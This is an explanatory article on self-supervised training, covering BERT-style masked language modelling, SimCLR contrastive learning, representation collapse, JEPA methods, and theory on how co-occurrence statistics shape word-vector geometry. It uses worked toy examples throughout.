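# What self-supervised training teaches a model, and how it differs from learning human labels

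## How a model can be trained without human labels

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on data that nobody has labelled. A program hides part of each example, or alters it, and the model has to predict the missing part or recognise that two altered copies came from the same example. The correct answer comes from the data itself. *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), notes that developers often use this method to build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that they later adapt to particular jobs.

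People sometimes dismiss a self-supervised model as a lookup of human labels. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "lookup" and "labels" and on how the training works, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### The vocabulary

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The *loss* is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct answer, and training changes the parameters in small steps so that the average loss falls. In supervised training each input $x_i$ comes with a label $y_i$, which people have usually assigned from a fixed list. The quantity to minimise is then

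$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

where $f$ is the network and $n$ the number of examples. Self-supervised training minimises an average of the same kind. What changes is where $y_i$ comes from.

A language model reads and predicts text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *encoder* is a network that turns an input into vectors, and the *representation* of an input is the vector of internal activations the encoder computes for it. *Pretraining* is the long first round of training on a large general dataset. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller dataset, usually labelled, for one task. Pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained their language encoder for four days on 4 or 16 of Google's Cloud TPU machines, depending on its size, and fine-tuned it in at most an hour on a single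 machine.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a frozen model's representations. The model is frozen so that training the probe cannot add the property to the representations. Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a lecture at Edinburgh, explains that high accuracy with a linear probe shows that the information is readily accessible, high accuracy with a deeper probe shows only that it is present, and low accuracy does not show that it is absent. In an early example, *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) describes a speech model that was trained without labels and then probed for 41 speech sounds. A linear probe got 64.6% right and a probe with one hidden layer got 72.5%, so some of the information was present but not in a form that a linear probe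 could use. An untrained network scored 27.6%. The labels in such an experiment are used only after pretraining and cannot change the model.

### Three kinds of target

| | Class label | Hidden token | Other view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | A photograph | A passage with some words hidden | One altered copy of a photograph |
| Correct answer | "Dog", from a fixed list | The word that stood there | The second altered copy, among copies of other photographs |
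| Where the answer comes from | A person looked at the photograph | A program kept the word before hiding it | A program made both copies |
| Possible answers | 1,000 in the ImageNet collection | 30,000 in BERT | 8,191 in SimCLR's default setting |

All three are classification problems in form, so papers on self-supervised training also use the word "label", which can mislead. For example, BERT's second pretraining task used yes-or-no labels that no person assigned. Each label recorded whether sentence B followed sentence A in the source or the program had drawn it at random.

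Human labels and self-supervised targets also group images differently. Two photographs of different dogs share the label "dog", but basic contrastive learning treats each photograph as a wrong answer for the other. If the encoder still gives them similar representations, the similarity has to come from the pictures, the alterations made to them and the network's design.

### One step of masked language modelling

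Masked language modelling (MLM) hides tokens in a text and trains the model to predict them from the rest. BERT's procedure became the template for this method.

BERT's pretraining program takes a passage of at most 512 tokens, picks 15% of the positions at random (about 77 in a passage of full length), and stores the tokens at those positions as the targets. It then replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues use the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the chosen word. The model usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but occasionally receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence.

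The 80/10/10 rule addresses a mismatch between pre-training and later tasks. Mask symbols do not occur in the text of later tasks, so a model that produced useful vectors only at mask symbols would be badly prepared for them. Under the rule, any ordinary-looking word might be a random substitute or might count towards the loss, so the encoder has to compute a contextual representation of every token. Random substitutes make up only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues judged too few to do harm.

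The encoder turns the edited passage $\tilde{x}$ into one vector per position. At each chosen position an output layer converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the cross-entropy, which here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, averaged over the set $M$ of chosen positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ln p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

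If the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. At 0.9 it would be about 0.11. A model that gave equal probability to each of 30,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 30{,}000 \approx 10.3$. Each training step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on one batch. BERT's training took a million such steps, with 256 sequences in each. The average loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities of the hidden tokens given their surroundings, so training pushes the model to use whatever in the text helps it estimate them.

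### One step of contrastive learning

The corresponding landmark for images is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues built at Google and described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar representations to two views of the same example and dissimilar representations to views of different examples. A view is a randomly altered copy of an example, and the alteration is called an augmentation.

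A SimCLR step starts with $N$ images. The program makes two views of each image by randomly cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. Cropping alone is not enough, because crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours and a network could match them by colour. An encoder computes a representation $h$ for each of the $2N$ views. A small additional network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a vector $z$, which is used to compute the loss. After training, the developers discard the projection head and keep $h$.

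For any given view, the other view of the same image is the *positive*, and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views in the batch are *negatives*. At SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images that makes 8,190 negatives. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. With $s^+$ for the similarity to the positive and $s^-_k$ for the similarity to the $k$-th of $K$ negatives, the loss is

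$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\ln\frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s^-_k/\tau)}.$$

The experimenter sets the temperature $\tau$, a positive number; a low temperature magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match, so the loss is again cross-entropy, with the batch in place of the vocabulary. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced this loss as InfoNCE. SimCLR's variant, which uses cosine similarity and a temperature, is called NT-Xent, but *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that the literature now mostly calls it InfoNCE too.

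In a toy case, a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 to each of three negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. The positive contributes $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$ and each negative $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The probability of the correct match is $6.05/(6.05 + 3 \times 1.22) \approx 0.623$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.623 \approx 0.47$. Under the gradient formula from Chen and colleagues, the update pulls the view towards its positive with a weight of about 0.75 and pushes it away from each negative with a weight of about 0.25.

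If the encoder gives every picture the same vector, all four similarities equal 1, each candidate gets a probability of one quarter at any temperature, and the loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the same as for uniform random guessing. A model that ignores its input therefore does badly, and it can lower the loss only by telling images apart. At the optimum, the score of a pair reflects how much more often its two members occur together than they would by chance.

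### Collapse, and training without negatives

The failure in that last example, in which a model gives every input the same representation, is called *collapse*. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a milder form, dimensional collapse, in which the representations differ but occupy only a low-dimensional part of the available space. Predicting hidden tokens gives some protection against collapse, since a model cannot predict different words in different places from the same vector. In contrastive learning, the negatives provide the protection. Several methods use neither hidden-token prediction nor negatives, so they need another safeguard.

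The difficulty is easiest to see in SimSiam, the method from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020). One encoder processes two views of an image, a small predictor network transforms the first output, and the loss is minus the cosine similarity between the result and the second output. The lowest possible loss is −1, which the model can reach by producing the same output for every image. SimSiam prevents this with *stop-gradient*, which treats the second output as a fixed target when computing parameter updates, so the error signal reaches the encoder only through the first branch. With stop-gradient, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder classified 67.7% of ImageNet images correctly. Without it, and with nothing else changed, the loss immediately dropped to −1 and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Removing the predictor hurt accuracy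 just as much.

Stop-gradient changes the path that training takes, although the collapsed solution still exists. This path avoids collapse, but the reason is less clear. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reproduces the effect in a much smaller classification setting, where the distance between embeddings shrinks towards zero under ordinary training but settles at a finite value under stop-gradient. Other methods constrain the representations more directly. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026) classifies Barlow Twins and VICReg as methods that penalise duplicate features, and SwAV as one that assigns views to clusters and predicts one view's cluster from the other.

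Latent prediction applies the idea of masking to representations. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a context encoder processes the visible part of an input, a target encoder processes the part to predict, and a predictor estimates the second representation from the first. The model doesn't have to reconstruct pixels, so it can drop unpredictable detail. But the target is itself learned, so it could collapse into something trivial during training. The usual remedy is to combine stop-gradient with a target encoder whose parameters are a moving average of the context encoder's. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) derived when a simplified linear JEPA escapes the collapsed state. Each direction in the representation has a ratio of drive to decay, which depends on how much the two views share and how the predictor is initialized. Directions with a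 ratio above 1 grow, and the others die away. Training runs with more than 800 variants on tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary.

Balestriero and LeCun wanted to replace such devices with a single penalty, SIGReg, which pushes the representations in a batch towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. A year later Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that the penalty is weaker than its theory suggests. They optimised batches of 256 vectors to satisfy SIGReg while confining them to 32 of 64 dimensions, and SIGReg's statistical test still accepted 90% of those batches. The test became stricter with larger batches but not with more random projections. Their replacement, PolarReg, constrains the lengths and directions of the vectors separately, and on ImageNet-1k it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its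 variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Engineers can now reliably prevent complete collapse but are still working on dimensional collapse.

### Where each objective is in use in 2026

Next-token prediction, the objective behind the GPT models, is self-supervised as well. The target is the token that comes next in the text, and for a text of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

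Next-token prediction is the usual pretraining objective for models that generate text. The model predicts each token using only the tokens to its left. Every position in the text supplies a target, whereas BERT gets targets from only 15% of positions.

Masked prediction has recently also been used to generate text. In training, a masked diffusion model draws a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text and divides the loss by that rate (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). It then generates text by filling in masked positions over several rounds. Examples include LLaDA, which scaled the method to billions of parameters, and the newer DiffusionGemma (*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models*, 2026). Some models now train on both the diffusion loss and a left-to-right prediction loss. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes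 one in which diffusion drafts several tokens at a time and a left-to-right pass checks them.

BERT-style masked language modeling (MLM) is still used to train encoders for search and classification, such as ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT. *NeoMME* (2026) cites Ettin, a comparison of encoders and next-token models with the same shape, data order and training recipe. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the next-token models did better at generation. According to *UltraBERT* (2026), the masking ratio of current encoders is largely a convention from BERT's day. MLM is also the standard way to adapt an encoder to a specialist field, but *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports that switching to next-token prediction for a while and then back to MLM produced better biomedical encoders, with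 gains of 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

Contrastive losses train embedding models, which place texts, images and other media in one space for search. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports using a contrastive loss that treats the other examples in the batch as negatives. Training with such a loss is not necessarily self-supervised, because people may have produced the pairs. Latent prediction is strongest in video and robotics. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 added a predictor for robotic planning, and *JEPA-WAM* (2026) feeds frozen features from the later V-JEPA 2.1 into a model that controls a robot.

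### What "a lookup of human labels" could mean

The phrase runs together claims about annotation, storage and provenance. Evidence against one of them can leave the other two untouched.

The claim that a model learns human labels can mean that its training targets are judgements people made about the examples. The way the program computes the targets shows whether this is true. It is false for BERT's pretraining and for SimCLR. BERT's only target for the gap in "my dog is …" is "hairy", because that is the word in the text, even though a person might also accept "shaggy" or "hungry". The claim is often true for fine-tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which adds a small classification layer to a pretrained encoder and trains on a labelled task. BERT, for example, was fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that people labelled for sentiment.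 The claim can therefore be false for one stage of a model's training and true for another. Other cases are mixed. Balestriero and LeCun count image–caption pairs as a supervised form of view, since a person wrote the caption.

According to the storage claim, the model keeps a table of inputs and answers and looks up the matching entry. A classifier trained on human labels may handle new photographs well, and a self-supervised model may have memorised its data, so the source of the targets doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The way to test it is to try the model on inputs that were not in its training data, especially near copies of training examples that have a different right answer. BERT went over its 3.3 billion training words about 40 times, so it had ample opportunity to memorise them. Its smaller version has 110 million parameters, or one for every thirty words, which is too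 few to store all the text verbatim. It might still store part of the text, and language models do memorise some passages.

Provenance is the hardest of the three to determine. People wrote Wikipedia and the books that BERT trained on, people took and selected the photographs in ImageNet, and researchers decided that distorting a picture's colours should not change what it counts as. In that sense, much of what these models contain came from people, and inspecting the loss function cannot show otherwise. The same is true of a student who learns geography from an atlas, so provenance does not determine whether the result is a table or something more general. Finding out how much depends on human authorship requires training on data that nobody composed as a description of anything, such as protein sequences or raw sound, and checking whether organised representations still form.

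## What theory says masked prediction must capture

The masked-prediction loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities of the hidden part, which strongly constrains what a successful model has to represent.

### The best possible prediction

Let $v$ be the visible part of an example and $h$ the hidden part. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the data and $q$ the model's. The average loss splits into two terms:

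$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q(h\mid v)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(h\mid v)\right] + \mathbb{E}_v\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid v)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid v)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the hidden part that remains however good the model is. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree in every context that occurs. Training can reduce only this second term, which Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, call the excess risk.

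In a toy language, every text is two words long and the four words, "ski", "snow", "beach" and "surf", are equally common. Each text whose words belong to the same season, including a repeated word, has probability 0.10, and each text that mixes seasons has probability 0.025. If the visible word is "ski", the hidden word is "ski" or "snow" with probability 0.4 each and "beach" or "surf" with probability 0.1 each. A model that ignores the visible word can do no better than assign each word a probability of 0.25, which gives a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Predicting the true conditional probabilities lowers the loss to 1.193. To achieve that reduction of 0.193, the model has to distinguish winter words from summer words. Distinguishing "ski" from "snow" doesn't reduce the loss further, because both give the same probabilities for the hidden word.

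The same holds for real text, where representing a feature of the context helps reduce the loss if that feature shifts the distribution of the hidden part, and not otherwise. BERT's output layer predicts from a single vector at the masked position, so that vector has to contain everything the prediction depends on, and two contexts that call for different predictions need different vectors.

The argument doesn't establish how the vectors are arranged, whether a linear probe could read the season from them, or whether training gets close to the minimum. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), which treats masked and next-token prediction in one framework, still describes the reason that token prediction yields broadly useful representations as "incompletely understood".

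BERT's loss scores each hidden token separately, whereas Cai and Shi's main results assume a loss that scores the whole hidden block together. If a passage hides both words of a city name that could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", the best output under BERT's loss is a separate distribution for each word, and the loss doesn't penalize the combination "New Angeles".

### Adding up the masks

*On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (Moreno-Muñoz, Recasens and Hauberg, 2023) proves that if a model's conditional probabilities all come from one joint distribution, its log-probabilities for hidden tokens can be combined to give the log-probability of the complete text, $\ln p(x)$. The sum has one term for each mask size, from one hidden token to the entire text. Each term is the average log-probability of a hidden token over all masks of that size.

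The proof uses the chain rule of probability, which says that the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens as they are revealed one at a time, in any order. Averaging over all orders turns each step into a masked prediction with a fixed number of tokens hidden. For the text "ski snow", the average log-probability of a token is $\ln 0.25 = -1.3863$ with both hidden and $\ln 0.4 = -0.9163$ with one hidden. These add up to $-2.3026$, or $\ln 0.10$, the log-probability of the text.

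In a model with latent variables (unobserved factors such as topic or season), $p(x)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the values those variables could take. Bayesian statisticians use it to compare models because it favours those that explain the data without being finely tuned to it. So masked prediction, summed over every mask size, trains a model on a standard statistical criterion.

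In practice nobody can sum over every mask, because a BERT passage of 512 tokens with 76 hidden has about $10^{92}$ possible masks. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues therefore checked how quickly estimates from random masks approach the exact value, using probabilistic PCA, a linear model whose marginal likelihood has a formula. The true log-likelihood was −60.34. Using one random mask at a time gave −60.44 with a standard deviation of 0.47, and averaging over 100 masks gave −60.34 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

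BERT always hides about 15% of the tokens, so it computes only one slice of the sum. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate biased, but found that training with a fixed rate of 20% still raised the exact marginal likelihood of their linear model. This is weaker support than it may seem, because data from probabilistic PCA form a single Gaussian cloud, whereas a text collection contains separate clusters, such as code, prose and recipes. The missing slices matter when the data are clustered in this way. The theorem also requires conditional probabilities that are consistent with each other. BERT's network computes them one context at a time, and its training doesn't force them to fit a single joint distribution.

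### Word vectors as the simplest case

It is easier to see how the vectors are arranged when the context is a single neighbouring word. This is roughly the case in word2vec, a 2013 program that learns one fixed vector for each word. Its training moves the vectors of words that often occur near each other closer together and moves those of unrelated words apart.

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a short window of text, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word $i$. The ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ is the factor by which seeing word $i$ changes the probability of word $j$ nearby. Its logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), therefore measures exactly the kind of shift that the conditional-distribution argument picks out. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*,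 work with a close approximation to it that always lies between −2 and 2:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry of $M^\star$ is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that training word2vec approximately amounts to choosing the word vectors whose inner products best reproduce this matrix, which means minimising $\|WW^\top - M^\star\|^2$, where each row of $W$ is one word's vector.

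The solution is a standard result of linear algebra. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. The scale factor is its eigenvalue. The best $d$-dimensional word vectors use the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. With fewer dimensions than words, the vectors can capture only the strongest patterns in the matrix.

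In the four-word language, $P_iP_j$ is always $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. For words from the same season, $M^\star = 0.0375/0.08125 \approx 0.46$. For words from different seasons, $M^\star = -0.0375/0.04375 \approx -0.86$. With the words in the order ski, snow, beach, surf, the matrix is

$$M^\star \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.46 & 0.46 & -0.86 & -0.86\\ 0.46 & 0.46 & -0.86 & -0.86\\ -0.86 & -0.86 & 0.46 & 0.46\\ -0.86 & -0.86 & 0.46 & 0.46\end{pmatrix}.$$

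Its top eigenvector is $\tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 2.64. A one-dimensional embedding therefore places "ski" and "snow" at +0.81 and "beach" and "surf" at −0.81. The only other nonzero eigenvalue, −0.79, belongs to the pattern $(1,1,1,1)$, which has the same value for every word and so can't separate them. The model first learns the difference between winter and summer, although the data contain no season label and no word for either season.

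We would get exactly these numbers if each text had a hidden season. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a text is about winter or summer, and the writer then picks each word independently, with probability 0.444 for each word that fits the season and 0.056 for each word that doesn't. Each pair of words from the same season then has probability 0.10, and each pair from different seasons has probability 0.025. The model is never given the coin's outcome, but that outcome makes the words correlate, so it is the pattern that best summarises the correlations.

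*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) had already derived word vectors from a hidden process of this sort. It treats text as the output of a random walk and fits the vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. The newer work is more specific about the shapes the vectors form.

### Circles, timelines and maps

Researchers had noticed that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to a symmetry in the text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

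In a matrix with this symmetry, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. For months numbered $t = 1, \dots, 12$, the two leading ones are $\cos(2\pi t/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi t/12)$. Plotting one against the other places the months around a circle in calendar order.

Later eigenvectors oscillate two, three or more times a year. On Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between months, which makes the amplitude of the $n$-th wave proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the range of the fall-off. The slow waves are therefore the largest, and the fast ones add ripples that appear only in a plot with more than two dimensions.

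Years don't repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. The theory fits word vectors from English Wikipedia well, but not perfectly. The curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb. The theory predicts the waves' relative sizes more reliably than their absolute sizes, because the real matrix has many negative eigenvalues that the simplest version of the mathematics leaves out.

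For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading patterns vary slowly from one side of the country to the other. Karkada and colleagues found that a formula based only on the distance between states broadly agreed with the vectors from Wikipedia, from a text-embedding model and from the language model Gemma 2 2B. They had to discard Gemma's first pattern, which picked out states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

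The slow waves also explain why a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, can read a date or a location from such vectors, as researchers have found in large language models. The slowest wave rises along most of a timeline, so it gives a rough estimate of the year. Adding faster waves straightens it out, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line. With $r$ coordinates, the squared error of the best probe falls roughly as $1/r$ for a timeline and as $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map. A probe can therefore succeed without a special mechanism for time or geography, because vectors that compress co-occurrence statistics are enough.

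### Removing the month pairs

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, the vectors would be little more than a compressed record of calendar phrases. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the matrix. For every pair of months they set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$, as if months occurred together purely by chance, which makes all the month–month entries of $M^\star$ zero. (They changed the statistics directly and did not filter the text and train again.)

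With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products between month vectors were also close to the co-occurrence values that the edit had removed.

The information about each month's place in the year came from the other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with "August". Each month's row in the matrix still contains those entries, which are enough to place it in the year. When Karkada and colleagues cut the vocabulary to the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still removed, the circle reappeared. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. The error fell as they added more non-month words, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

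The four-word language behaves in the same way. If we set every entry among "ski" and "snow" to zero and leave the rest unchanged, the top eigenvector still gives the two words the same value, opposite in sign to "beach" and "surf". In the one-dimensional embedding, their inner product is about 0.41, close to the 0.46 we erased. The model recovers the link between "ski" and "snow" because both words tend not to appear with "beach" and "surf".

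Compression is essential here because, with as many dimensions as words, the inner products just reproduce the matrix, including its zeros. A lookup table of pair counts would show no special connection between "January" and "February". The smaller embedding does connect them, because it has to represent the whole vocabulary with the same few coordinates.

Karkada and colleagues explain the robustness with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is $P(i)\,(1+g(t-t_i))$, where $g$ is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over $t$ gives

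$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\left[1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\right],$$

where $\tilde K$ measures the overlap between two bumps. The symmetry that the circle needs then follows from the model and no longer has to be an assumption. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while removing the month pairs changes only $12^2 = 144$ entries. With enough seasonal words, the edit is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors.

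This is fairly strong evidence against a simple version of the storage claim, at least for word vectors, because the model can reproduce a relation even after the direct evidence for it has been deleted. The result still depends on human writing, since people wrote every sentence that associates skiing with December.

### Analogies and hierarchies

Similar arguments explain two other well-known patterns in word vectors. One is the analogy, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The ratio $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ is then a product with one factor per attribute.

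Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With $d$ attributes, the PMI matrix has at most $d+1$ independent patterns, and each word's vector is a linear function of its attributes plus a constant. The attributes of "queen" equal those of "king" minus "man" plus "woman", so the vectors obey the same equation exactly. Without the logarithm, the vectors also pick up patterns that mix several attributes as the number of dimensions grows, and the equation no longer holds. The logarithm also gave better results in practice, with vectors built from Wikipedia and tested on a standard set of 19,544 analogies.

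Like the circle of months, analogies persist when the word pairs they involve are deleted. Korchinski and colleagues reproduced this in their model and found that analogies could also persist under random noise, even when the vocabulary contained only 15% of the possible attribute combinations.

The other pattern is the hierarchy of categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a hand-built network that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". They found that words further apart in the network occur together less often. In the curve they fitted to a small tree of organisms, each extra link reduces the normalised co-occurrence to about 29% of its previous value.

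They then proved that, on an idealised tree, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches before narrow ones. The first varies only with the level in the tree, the next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Word vectors from co-occurrence data followed this order across many sampled trees, and so did the output vectors of Gemma 2B, much more closely than a baseline with shuffled words. WordNet, which people compiled by hand, was used only to measure the results, not for training.

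In language models, the direction that turns "animal" into "bird" tends to be at right angles to the direction for "animal" itself. Nava and Wyart also found nearly the same pattern in vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. Others had explained the pattern by its usefulness, since it seems a sensible way to handle categories separately. Its usefulness isn't needed to explain why it exists, though a model may well use it.

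### From word pairs to whole contexts

All of these derivations apply to models with one fixed vector per word. BERT and GPT compute a new vector for each word in each context, and the theory for them is much less complete.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used the whole preceding text as context instead of a neighbouring word. Their matrix records which words ever follow each context, with the average subtracted from each column. Next-token training produces word and context vectors that approximately factor this matrix, and the model learns the strongest factors first. In a small artificial dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the first factor separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals.

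To keep the mathematics tractable, the analysis assumes that training can set each context's vector freely, as if it were an entry in a table. A real network has to compute the vector from the words, which lets it handle sentences it has never seen. The analysis therefore describes how training tends to arrange the vectors of familiar contexts, but not how a network generalises to new ones.

Static statistics do not capture, for example, how context changes Gemma's representation of "May". When the prompt is only "May", the word's vector stays off the circle of months through all the layers. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the vector moves into place on the circle as it passes through the layers. Karkada and colleagues list this effect among those their theory does not explain.

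Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, use attention to move information from one position in a text to another. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much context matters and when in training it starts to matter. They replaced the attention in Pythia, a family of next-token models, with its average over a large corpus, so that the attention from one word to another no longer depended on the sentence. In models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, this barely changed the loss early in training. The losses with original and averaged attention began to diverge around the time the models learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern by copying from earlier in the same text, and the gap kept widening.

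Corpus averages therefore describe a model well early in training but only partly later. Adler and colleagues found that a predictor based on co-occurrence did worse than one based on the model's own average attention, even at predicting the average vector of each word. The co-occurrence results are best read as describing the layout that deep models start from and partly keep. The conditional-distribution argument, by contrast, applies to any architecture, but it shows only which distinctions must be present.

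### Mode blindness

The conditional-distribution argument assumes that a model reaches the exact minimum of its training loss, but real models only come close. Cai and Shi (August 2026) found that a model can come extremely close and still be badly wrong about the data as a whole.

Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose, and a model has learned each kind perfectly but behaves as if 90% of the corpus were code. When a text is entirely hidden, the model's predictions are poor, and the excess loss is about 0.51. If the model sees enough of the text to make the true odds a million to one in favour of code, its own odds are nine million to one, and its predictions for the hidden part are practically correct. The error is also negligible when the visible part points just as clearly to prose. The average excess loss is then a few millionths, which leaves almost nothing for training to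 correct.

Masked prediction can give a model very little signal to correct the proportions of the modes, which are the separate clusters in the data. Cai and Shi call this *mode blindness*. They proved that, if large visible contexts reveal the mode, the excess loss from wrong proportions shrinks exponentially as the smallest visible context grows, while the error in the proportions can stay large. The training signal depends on how uncertain the mode remains after the model has seen the visible part.

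An experiment on an artificial mixture of two modes, using sequences of 63 symbols, confirmed the effect. The two modes were equally common, but the model started by giving one of them a proportion of 0.4. When every mask left at least 31 symbols visible, the theory predicted that halving the error would take 1.11 billion training steps, and no run managed it within 100,000. When 10% of the masks left only one symbol visible, the prediction fell to 770 steps. Exact gradient descent took 776, and ordinary training with random samples took a median of 900.

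BERT leaves about 85% of each passage visible, which is usually enough to tell code from prose. Its masks also omit the terms of the marginal-likelihood sum that have little or nothing visible, and those are the terms that would correct the proportions. This is why the encouraging result for probabilistic PCA, which has only one cluster, doesn't carry over. Masked diffusion models vary the masking rate, so they train on some examples that are almost entirely hidden, and these can supply the missing signal. But Cai and Shi showed that a guarantee for every possible dataset requires a schedule that sometimes hides everything and a loss that scores the hidden block as a whole. If the loss scores tokens one by one, the model can learn from a fully hidden text only how common each token is at each position.

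Mode blindness has little effect on the quality of representations. The model in the example can distinguish code from prose and would be a good starting point for a classifier. But it would give a poor estimate of how common each kind of text is, and sampling from it without a prompt would produce far too much code.

### When hiding the target helps

A model could also learn without masking, by compressing an entire input and reconstructing it, as an ordinary autoencoder does. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, worked out when masking does better.

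In their model, each example has $d$ coordinates. A single hidden factor affects all of them, and each coordinate also has its own independent noise, which is stronger in some than in others. The learner has to summarise the example in one number, and so must choose a direction $r$ in the data. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the coordinates and $\rho$ for the fraction hidden, the part of the loss that favours one direction over another is

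$$\text{nothing hidden: } r^\top \Sigma\, r, \qquad\quad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\, r^\top(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r.$$

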